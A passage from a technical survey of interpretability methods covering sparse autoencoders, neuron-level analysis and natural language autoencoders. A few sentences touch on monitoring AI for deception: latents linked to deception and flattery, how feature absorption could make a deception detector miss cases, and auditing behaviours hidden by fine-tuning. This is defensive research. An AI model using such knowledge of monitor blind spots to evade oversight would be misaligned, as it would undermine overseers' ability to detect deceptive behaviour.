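4. Calculate how the loss would change with each weight. For the decoder directions, discard the part of this gradient that would only change their length.
5. Adjust the weights slightly with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm.
6. Rescale every decoder direction to length 1.

The network under study stays frozen during training. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and reaches full strength after 50,000 steps, or about 205 million vectors, which probably gives latents time to become useful before the penalty can stop them from activating. McDougall and colleagues also briefly trained a few of the finished SAEs further, using a loss that also measures how much the network's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

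### An example with three latents

The earlier example had a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions A, B and C are 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has found these directions exactly, so that each of its three latents uses one of them as both its encoder weights and its decoder direction, with all biases at zero.

When only A is active, the codes are 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the codes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is half the size of the input. Codes of 1, 1 and 0 would have reconstructed the input exactly, so the dictionary is correct. The error comes from the encoder, which calculates each code separately and can't correct for the overlap between A and B.

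Other encoder weights don't solve the problem. For A's code to be 1 whether A occurs alone, with B or with C, its weights would have to be orthogonal to the directions of both B and C. In two dimensions, only all-zero weights meet this condition, and a latent with those weights couldn't detect A.

A larger dictionary can remove the error, but the result is misleading. If we add a latent for each pair of features, pointing along the sum of their directions, then double all the encoder weights and set every bias to −1, each single feature and each pair activates exactly one latent with a code of 1, and every reconstruction is exact. This solution improves both reconstruction and sparsity, but A's latent no longer fires when A occurs with B, and real SAEs have a similar fault.

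### Shrinkage and the designs that avoid it

The L1 penalty also makes codes too small. Take a single latent whose direction exactly matches a feature of strength 1. The loss for a code *z* is

(1 − *z*)² + λ*z*

The slope of the loss is −2(1 − *z*) + λ, which is zero at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best code is 0.9 even though the true strength is 1. For a feature of strength *a*, the best code is *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is below λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers every nonzero code by 0.1 and removes any feature weaker than 0.1.

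Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, looked for this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the codes that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these codes were on average larger than the encoder's, as the calculation predicts. Using them instead closed only part of the reconstruction gap to SAEs trained without the penalty, so the rest must come from a worse dictionary or a worse choice of active latents.

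The TopK alternative has no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest codes for each token and sets the others to zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. The researcher sets L0, the average number of active latents per token, directly by choosing *k*, instead of searching for the penalty weight λ that produces it. The disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of latents, however many features its vector contains.

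In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this limit by keeping the largest codes across a whole batch. Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with codes of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 and the other with codes of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. TopK keeps two codes for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are three from the first token and one from the second. In a trained SAE, some tokens kept a single code and others more than 80. A token's codes shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so after training a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest code kept in each.

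JumpReLU, the design in both Gemma Scope releases, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias can also set weak scores to zero, but the bias lowers strong scores too. With a bias of −0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.4, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves it at 0.9. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their codes, so shrinking a code without making it zero doesn't reduce the penalty. The count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold.

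In the original JumpReLU design, the researcher still has to tune λ to reach a given L0. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance between L0 and a target value. They also penalise latents that fire very often. With an aggressive setting of this second penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens.

The differences between these newer designs are fairly small. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU and did less harm to the network's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it again reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but it did less harm to predictions only at the lowest *k* tested, 16. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better overall.

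### What the first large dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues chose a very simple network, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and examined one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. Some of its latents responded to a specific kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and had no counterpart among the neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the typical latent was interpretable. More training data made the latents seem sharper, but they found no satisfactory single measure of a dictionary's quality.

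Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

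The dictionary with 34 million latents had one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for brain science. Many latents across the dictionaries responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the SAEs had trained only on text. Amplifying some of them changed the model's output in ways that matched their meaning. Templeton and colleagues chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret, so the examples show that such latents exist, but not that most latents are like them.

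"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports latents related to deception, flattery and insecure code. It cautions against reading much into them, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. A latent for deception might fire simply because the text is about someone lying.

Soon afterwards, Gao and colleagues reported training a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. They say many of the latents did not yet have a single clear meaning when viewed on random examples rather than on those that activated them most strongly.

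### Dead latents

A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives it no gradient and it can't recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left only about 12 million of its 34 million latents working. A few of the latents counted as dead may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

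Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents during training by resetting their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead added a small auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents, usually 512 of them, to predict the error left by the active latents, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. Gao and colleagues also initialised the encoder as a copy of the decoder. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without them. The Qwen Team used the same auxiliary loss for *Qwen-Scope* and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. When a constant offset in the activations causes latents to die, centring the activations is a more direct solution.

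### Feature splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, one general latent often splits into several specific ones. A latent for mathematics, for example, might become separate latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splitting, they train a classifier on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. A clear jump in accuracy from one latent to two suggests that the concept has split. Splitting does little harm if a researcher finds all the resulting latents, and the finer distinction may be useful.

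Feature absorption is more serious because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. A latent seems to represent a general concept but does not activate on some examples of it, where a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this by asking Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word. They chose this task because the correct answer is always known.

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on all such words and no others. It didn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally fires,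 so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Two ablations confirmed that the network was using the "starts with S" component of latent 1085's direction. Removing the whole latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing only the rest of the direction, without the "starts with S" component, had no significant effect.

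The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An SAE with a latent for each needs two codes of 1 on the word "short", so its L1 penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector equally well by itself with a code of √2, as long as the "starts with S" latent is inactive. The penalty then falls to 1.41λ. Penalizing the number of active latents, as JumpReLU does, gives the same incentive because only one latent is active instead of two.

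Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones with L1 and TopK designs. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. It also can't be used after layer 17, where the spelling information has already moved to other tokens. First letters may be an unusually bad case because every word token implies its own first letter, so the exact rates may not apply to other concepts. Even occasional gaps matter for monitoring, though, because a latent for deceptive behaviour might miss arbitrary cases, and inspecting its strongest examples wouldn't reveal this.

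### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

The main response to absorption so far is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. Its loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each of which uses only the first *m* latents:

*L* = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

With sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, for example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own. This favours general concepts at the start of the dictionary. If a "starts with S" latent in the first group didn't activate on "short", the first reconstruction would get worse, because the specific latent that activates instead is in a later group. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release uses a version of this loss partly to reduce absorption.

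However, the inner groups are in effect very small SAEs, which have a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, a latent mixes in parts of other features that tend to occur with its own. Suppose an SAE has one latent to represent two orthogonal features. The parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%, and the child never occurs alone. The average squared error is 0.10 if the latent points exactly along the parent but falls to 0.07 if it tilts about 17 degrees towards the child, so the wrong direction gives a better reconstruction. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

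To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had absorbed parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents learn the features. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

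In another test, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files. The theory predicts this kind of parent-child relationship.

A smaller dictionary thus reduces absorption but increases hedging. For hierarchical features, the two faults push the general latent's encoder weights in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving the inner reconstructions less weight. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one beat both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several tests. One test favoured higher weights, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. They also show that no single weighting can remove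 both faults for every feature.

### Choosing the dictionary size and L0

Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to make these choices. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a direction for each possible vector. Such a dictionary would contain no information about structure.

A larger dictionary generally helps with rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in text, the more latents a dictionary needs to have one that represents it. A researcher looking for a particular chemical may need millions of latents. Because of absorption, however, someone who wants a reliable detector for a broad category has reason to prefer a smaller dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE.

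The evidence on L0 is mixed. In the first-letter experiments, SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, and those with a high L0 had the opposite problem. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the balance point varied by letter.

Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to describe with simple token patterns, while McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect of L0 on interpretability. Both results could be correct, because the two teams measured different things. Gao and colleagues used a program that can only list short token sequences, whereas McDougall and colleagues had a language model write descriptions, which can cover more abstract latents.

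*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most people who want latents related to some behaviour. The Qwen Team mostly used 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, with an L0 of 50 or 100. These are sensible starting points, but if a conclusion depends on a latent, it is worth checking that latent at a second dictionary size, because splitting and hedging change with size.

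### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not the computation that produced them. Related tools use the same kind of sparse latents to predict something else:

| Tool | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one site | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to an MLP block | The output of that block |
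| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The same activations at all those layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs to MLP blocks at several layers | The outputs of those blocks |

A transcoder latent detects something in the MLP block's input and adds a direction to its output, so it represents a small part of what the block does. This helps researchers trace how a network reaches an answer. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between latents in different transcoders are linear, and researchers can calculate how much one latent contributes to another.

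Part of an MLP block's computation is nearly linear, and ordinary transcoders use up latents to approximate it. A skip transcoder adds a single matrix that maps the input directly to the output, which leaves the latents free for the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved reconstruction at a given L0. In earlier work from the same team, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders on Gemma 2 2B harmed the network's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0. They suggested several possible reasons, including the different kind of MLP block in Gemma 2 and errors in their own code.

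A feature may stay in the residual stream for many layers, and separate SAEs would each have to learn it again. A crosscoder latent has one code but a separate decoder direction for each layer, so a single latent can represent the feature across layers. In Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, which prevents it from using later activations to explain earlier ones. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two different networks to look for shared features.

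### Open collections

Training at this scale takes a lot of compute, so many researchers start from published dictionaries. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. It includes transcoders and SAEs for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer. Most come in sizes of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers in each model have a wider choice, with up to a million latents for the residual stream, and a crosscoder that spans all four. Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models.

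*Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) provides SAEs with 32,000 to 128,000 latents for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token. Six of the seven are base versions, so anyone using these SAEs to study a chat model should first check that they still reconstruct its activations well.

Fewer SAEs are available for larger models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, but only for layer 50. The online catalogue Neuronpedia lists BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, a set for a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, and a collection of Matryoshka SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses published transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen 3 models, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also releases its own TopK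 transcoders.

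## Reading the network's own neurons

Reading the network's own neurons avoids training a sparse autoencoder and faults such as absorption, but it is useful only if individual neurons are interpretable. By 2023 most researchers had concluded that they usually aren't, but several groups have since reopened the question.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against treating individual neurons as interpretable units came from InceptionV1. One unit in a late layer, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit from the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons from which later layers could recover it.

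Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two sets of ratings from 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

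Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two further reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Networks seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next and to spread single facts over many neurons.

### InceptionV1, retrained and reread

A low rating shows that someone failed to find a meaning, and their tools may have been inadequate. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues this in an October 2026 essay that he presents as an informal working hypothesis. He attributes part of the problem to InceptionV1's architecture, which made its later layers learn badly. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. By his account, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret, whereas the first studies had found almost none that were.

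Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Cammarata found that they responded to broader categories instead. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger versions neurons for specific cars replaced it.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a news report on Cammarata's essay, describes a more extreme test. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 neurons and no residual stream that could carry signals around it. Cammarata cut the layer to 10 neurons and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable. One covered curves and loops, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered many kinds of circle. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because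 the hypothesis predicts overlap mainly for rare features, and curves and circles are common in photographs.

The two famous examples also look different with newer tools. Researchers often study an image neuron by synthesising the picture that excites it most. According to 高, this optimisation takes shortcuts, and because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appear in the synthetic pictures whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis close to the activations that real images produce and also looked for what suppresses each neuron most. Unit 4e:55 then appeared to detect V shapes. Fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the spray from a fireboat excite it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

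To study the dog neurons, the team traced gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it. They concluded that these neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as the dogs in many photographs or a car seen from the front. Under the superposition interpretation, later neurons must recover the car from the combination, but Cammarata says none do. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

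A label as broad as "V shape" is easy to fit to pictures after the fact. A better test would be to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new objects, including V-shaped ones that look nothing like cats, cars or flames.

### Recursive generalization and the 90% estimate

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron first learns to detect one pattern during training, then related patterns, then patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

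Under superposition, a neuron can respond to two concepts simply because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of them helps a researcher very little in predicting the others. Under recursive generalization, the neuron's response to each new concept develops from its response to an earlier one, and a researcher can trace the sequence. The two accounts therefore predict different training histories. Cammarata reports that the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 did extend their responses step by step to related concepts. This kind of evidence matters because, without it, someone could use recursive generalization to connect almost any two concepts by adding enough intermediate steps.

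His estimate for language models counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons. In most current language models, a neuron takes two readings of its input *x* from the residual stream, a gate reading *g*·*x* and an "up" reading *u*·*x*, and multiplies them after passing the first through a smooth function called SiLU:

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

It then adds *a* times a fixed output direction to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. With a gate reading of 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so an up reading of 2 produces an activation of 5.7 and an up reading of −2 produces −5.7. With a gate reading of −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the same up readings produce activations of about −0.3 and 0.3. A neuron can therefore add its output direction in some contexts (one pole) and subtract it in others (the other pole).

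In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He warns against relying on these numbers, which he included because early reviewers wanted a rough figure. The count depends heavily on whether weak activations are included. One neuron responds to the Titanic at full strength, but its weak activations also include other voyages and steam engines, and whether that is still one job is a matter of taste. Tools can also make a neuron seem to have more unrelated jobs than it does. Some of this neuron's "unrelated" jobs were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text.

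The model, the tools and the standard for a pass all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise doesn't measure how much networks have changed.

### Circuits made of neurons

Evidence from the research lab Transluce depends much less on judgements about what counts as one job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". The measure *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

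To choose a circuit, they multiplied each neuron's change in activation between the two sentences by the effect that a small change in that neuron would have on *m*, and kept the neurons with the largest results. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(full) − *m*(none)]

Here *m*(full) is the score of the unmodified model, and *m*(none) is the score with every neuron fixed. Suppose the model favours the right verb by 5 points when unmodified, by 1 with every neuron fixed, and by 4.6 with only the circuit's neurons left free. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit's neurons fixed and all the others left free. It should be close to 0, because otherwise neurons outside the circuit can also make the model favour the right verb.

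Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons per token, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. This circuit was as sparse as those built from SAE latents. Arora and colleagues selected circuits on 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others.

Two changes of method account for the difference from earlier work. The first was to use the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Previous comparisons had used the MLP output as the "neuron" baseline, but by that point the block has already mixed its neurons into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The second was to estimate each neuron's effect with RelP instead of the usual integrated gradients, which averages over several steps between the two sentences and is noisy in deep networks. RelP uses a linear approximation that matches the network on the input in question,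 and it takes one backward pass instead of ten.

In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. Both tasks are narrow, and the circuits contain only MLP neurons while the attention blocks keep working normally. The 200 neurons are therefore only part of the mechanism that chooses the verb, namely the MLP's contribution.

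### How many activations the network needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the predictions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in general. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. For every token and layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

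Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come from its extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues define these as values above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and most of their other results concern these values. But loss is averaged over all tokens, so a 2.9% rise could be a small increase on every token or a large increase on a few difficult ones. Someone studying rare behaviour would need to know which.

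The 92.2% also leaves out the model's shared expert, which works on every token alongside the chosen experts and which the test left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the test keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Neuron use is still fairly sparse in both cases.

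The more serious objection concerns scale. inneratom-ai measured 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold:

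| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Explaining everything that Gemma 3 27B does on one token would thus mean starting from 286,000 active neurons, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. An SAE with an L0 of 30 to 60 describes the activations at one site using roughly a hundredth as many units as there are active neurons in a layer, though it leaves some of the activations unexplained. The Transluce circuits were small because they had to explain only one choice between two verbs. Neurons seem much more manageable for tracing a single decision than for describing a large model completely.

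A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective than it is, because it receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The effect may be weaker in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, but inneratom-ai hasn't repeated the test on that model.

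### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things one neuron does. For a given firing, they started by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, rather than by comparing the texts that activate the neuron. They called the result a subcircuit. They worked out what each subcircuit computes and clustered the subcircuits into modes. Two firings on very different texts can belong to the same mode if the network uses them in the same way.

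Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The rest had only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The number of modes depends on how readily the clustering merges subcircuits, and a method that merges them too readily would find one mode almost anywhere. The study therefore includes random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to have one coherent function. If most random directions also had a single dominant mode, the finding would come from the clustering rather than from the neurons. The gap between neurons and random directions is better evidence than the mode count alone.

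### What the descriptions could predict

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Tigges and colleagues then tested what another model could do with the description alone.

In the detection test, a judge model read a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy test because few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, so a vague description such as "American places" would also do well. Testing with passages about Utah or Wyoming would show whether the description is specific enough.

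Simulation is harder, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then substituted the simulated activations, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This is the strongest of the three tests, since a description scores well only if it captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that the network uses. However, the test covers only the high-activation range, so it can't show whether the description fits weaker firings.

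The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that lets them do this has identified something that drives the neuron. It could still be incomplete, because a neuron may respond to several kinds of input, and just one of them is enough to make it fire very strongly.

All these results depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that interpretability is most useful for behaviour nobody anticipated, and asks for tests on unusual inputs such as gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does, which is a good minimum standard.

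### Is there superposition in the neurons?

Some of the disagreement comes from treating superposition in the MLP layer and superposition in the residual stream as one question. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two. Readable neurons would be evidence against superposition in the MLP layer, but they would show little about the residual stream.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is near its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs compression far more. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons read from and write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Another reason is that overlapping directions produce false readings, called interference. Linsefors thinks that superposition everywhere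 would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. Part of her argument comes from toy models, and she presents her conclusion as her current belief, not as something she has demonstrated.

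In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic hold the older view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They agree with Linsefors that features have to share a narrow residual stream. Two units may therefore have a large weight between them only because their directions happen to overlap in the stream, which is a problem even for someone who can read every neuron. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A researcher who read a circuit off the weights alone would include these meaningless links, which is a reason to trace circuits on actual inputs, as Arora and colleagues do.

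Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, narrowed the dispute over neurons by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A rater judging by these texts would call the neuron polysemantic, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

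That is good evidence that neurons' outputs are usually coherent. But the John neuron has one function only if we define function by its output. If we define it by the inputs that activate the neuron, it has at least two. Someone predicting the next word can treat it as one unit, but someone using it to detect hacking tools would get false alarms from Bible passages.

Their other findings only partly answer the remaining objections. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They did usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

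### When to start with neurons

Neurons are a sensible first choice for finding out how a network arrived at a particular answer. They need no training, and a circuit built from them has no reconstruction error. They also make it easier to compare versions of a network, because a fine-tuned model keeps the same neurons as its base model, whereas a separately trained dictionary may divide the activations differently each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared a base model with its fine-tuned version neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in the model.

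Individual neurons are less suitable for getting a single reliable signal for a concept. The semi-NMF patterns for the days of the week, for example, each involved a group of neurons, so no single neuron would have captured the whole pattern. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When labels are available, a classifier or a difference of means is the better starting point.

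Neurons also leave out what the attention blocks compute, and they don't give a readable set of coordinates for the residual stream, so researchers still need learned directions there. Zeroing weak activations has little effect on average, but there are many of them, and small contributions in the same direction can add up. Before ignoring them in a particular case, a researcher should zero them and check that the behaviour under study still occurs.

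## Training a model to describe activations in words

Dictionaries, clusters and neurons all give researchers a list of units to label. Researchers can instead have a language model read an activation vector and describe it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, showed how to train such a model without correct descriptions to learn from. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) reconstructs activation vectors, as a sparse autoencoder does, but its intermediate representation is English text. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

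### From vector to text and back

An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the network under study. The verbaliser *V* is a full copy. It gets a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, in which the activation vector *h* takes the place of one token, and it writes a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor *R* is a shorter copy that stops at the layer where the recording took place. It reads *z* without seeing *h*, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its final activation vector into an estimate of *h*. Training minimises the average squared error:

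*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², with *z* sampled from *V*(*h*)

Both vectors have length 1 in this comparison, so the error equals 2 − 2 cos(*h*, *R*(*z*)). The error depends only on the angle between them, so training doesn't reward the text for describing the original length of *h*.

Before training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-network vector as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up stage, in which they cut documents off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries. This usually gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude guesses the features from the text without seeing the activations, so the NLA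 initially learns to imitate a reader's guesses.

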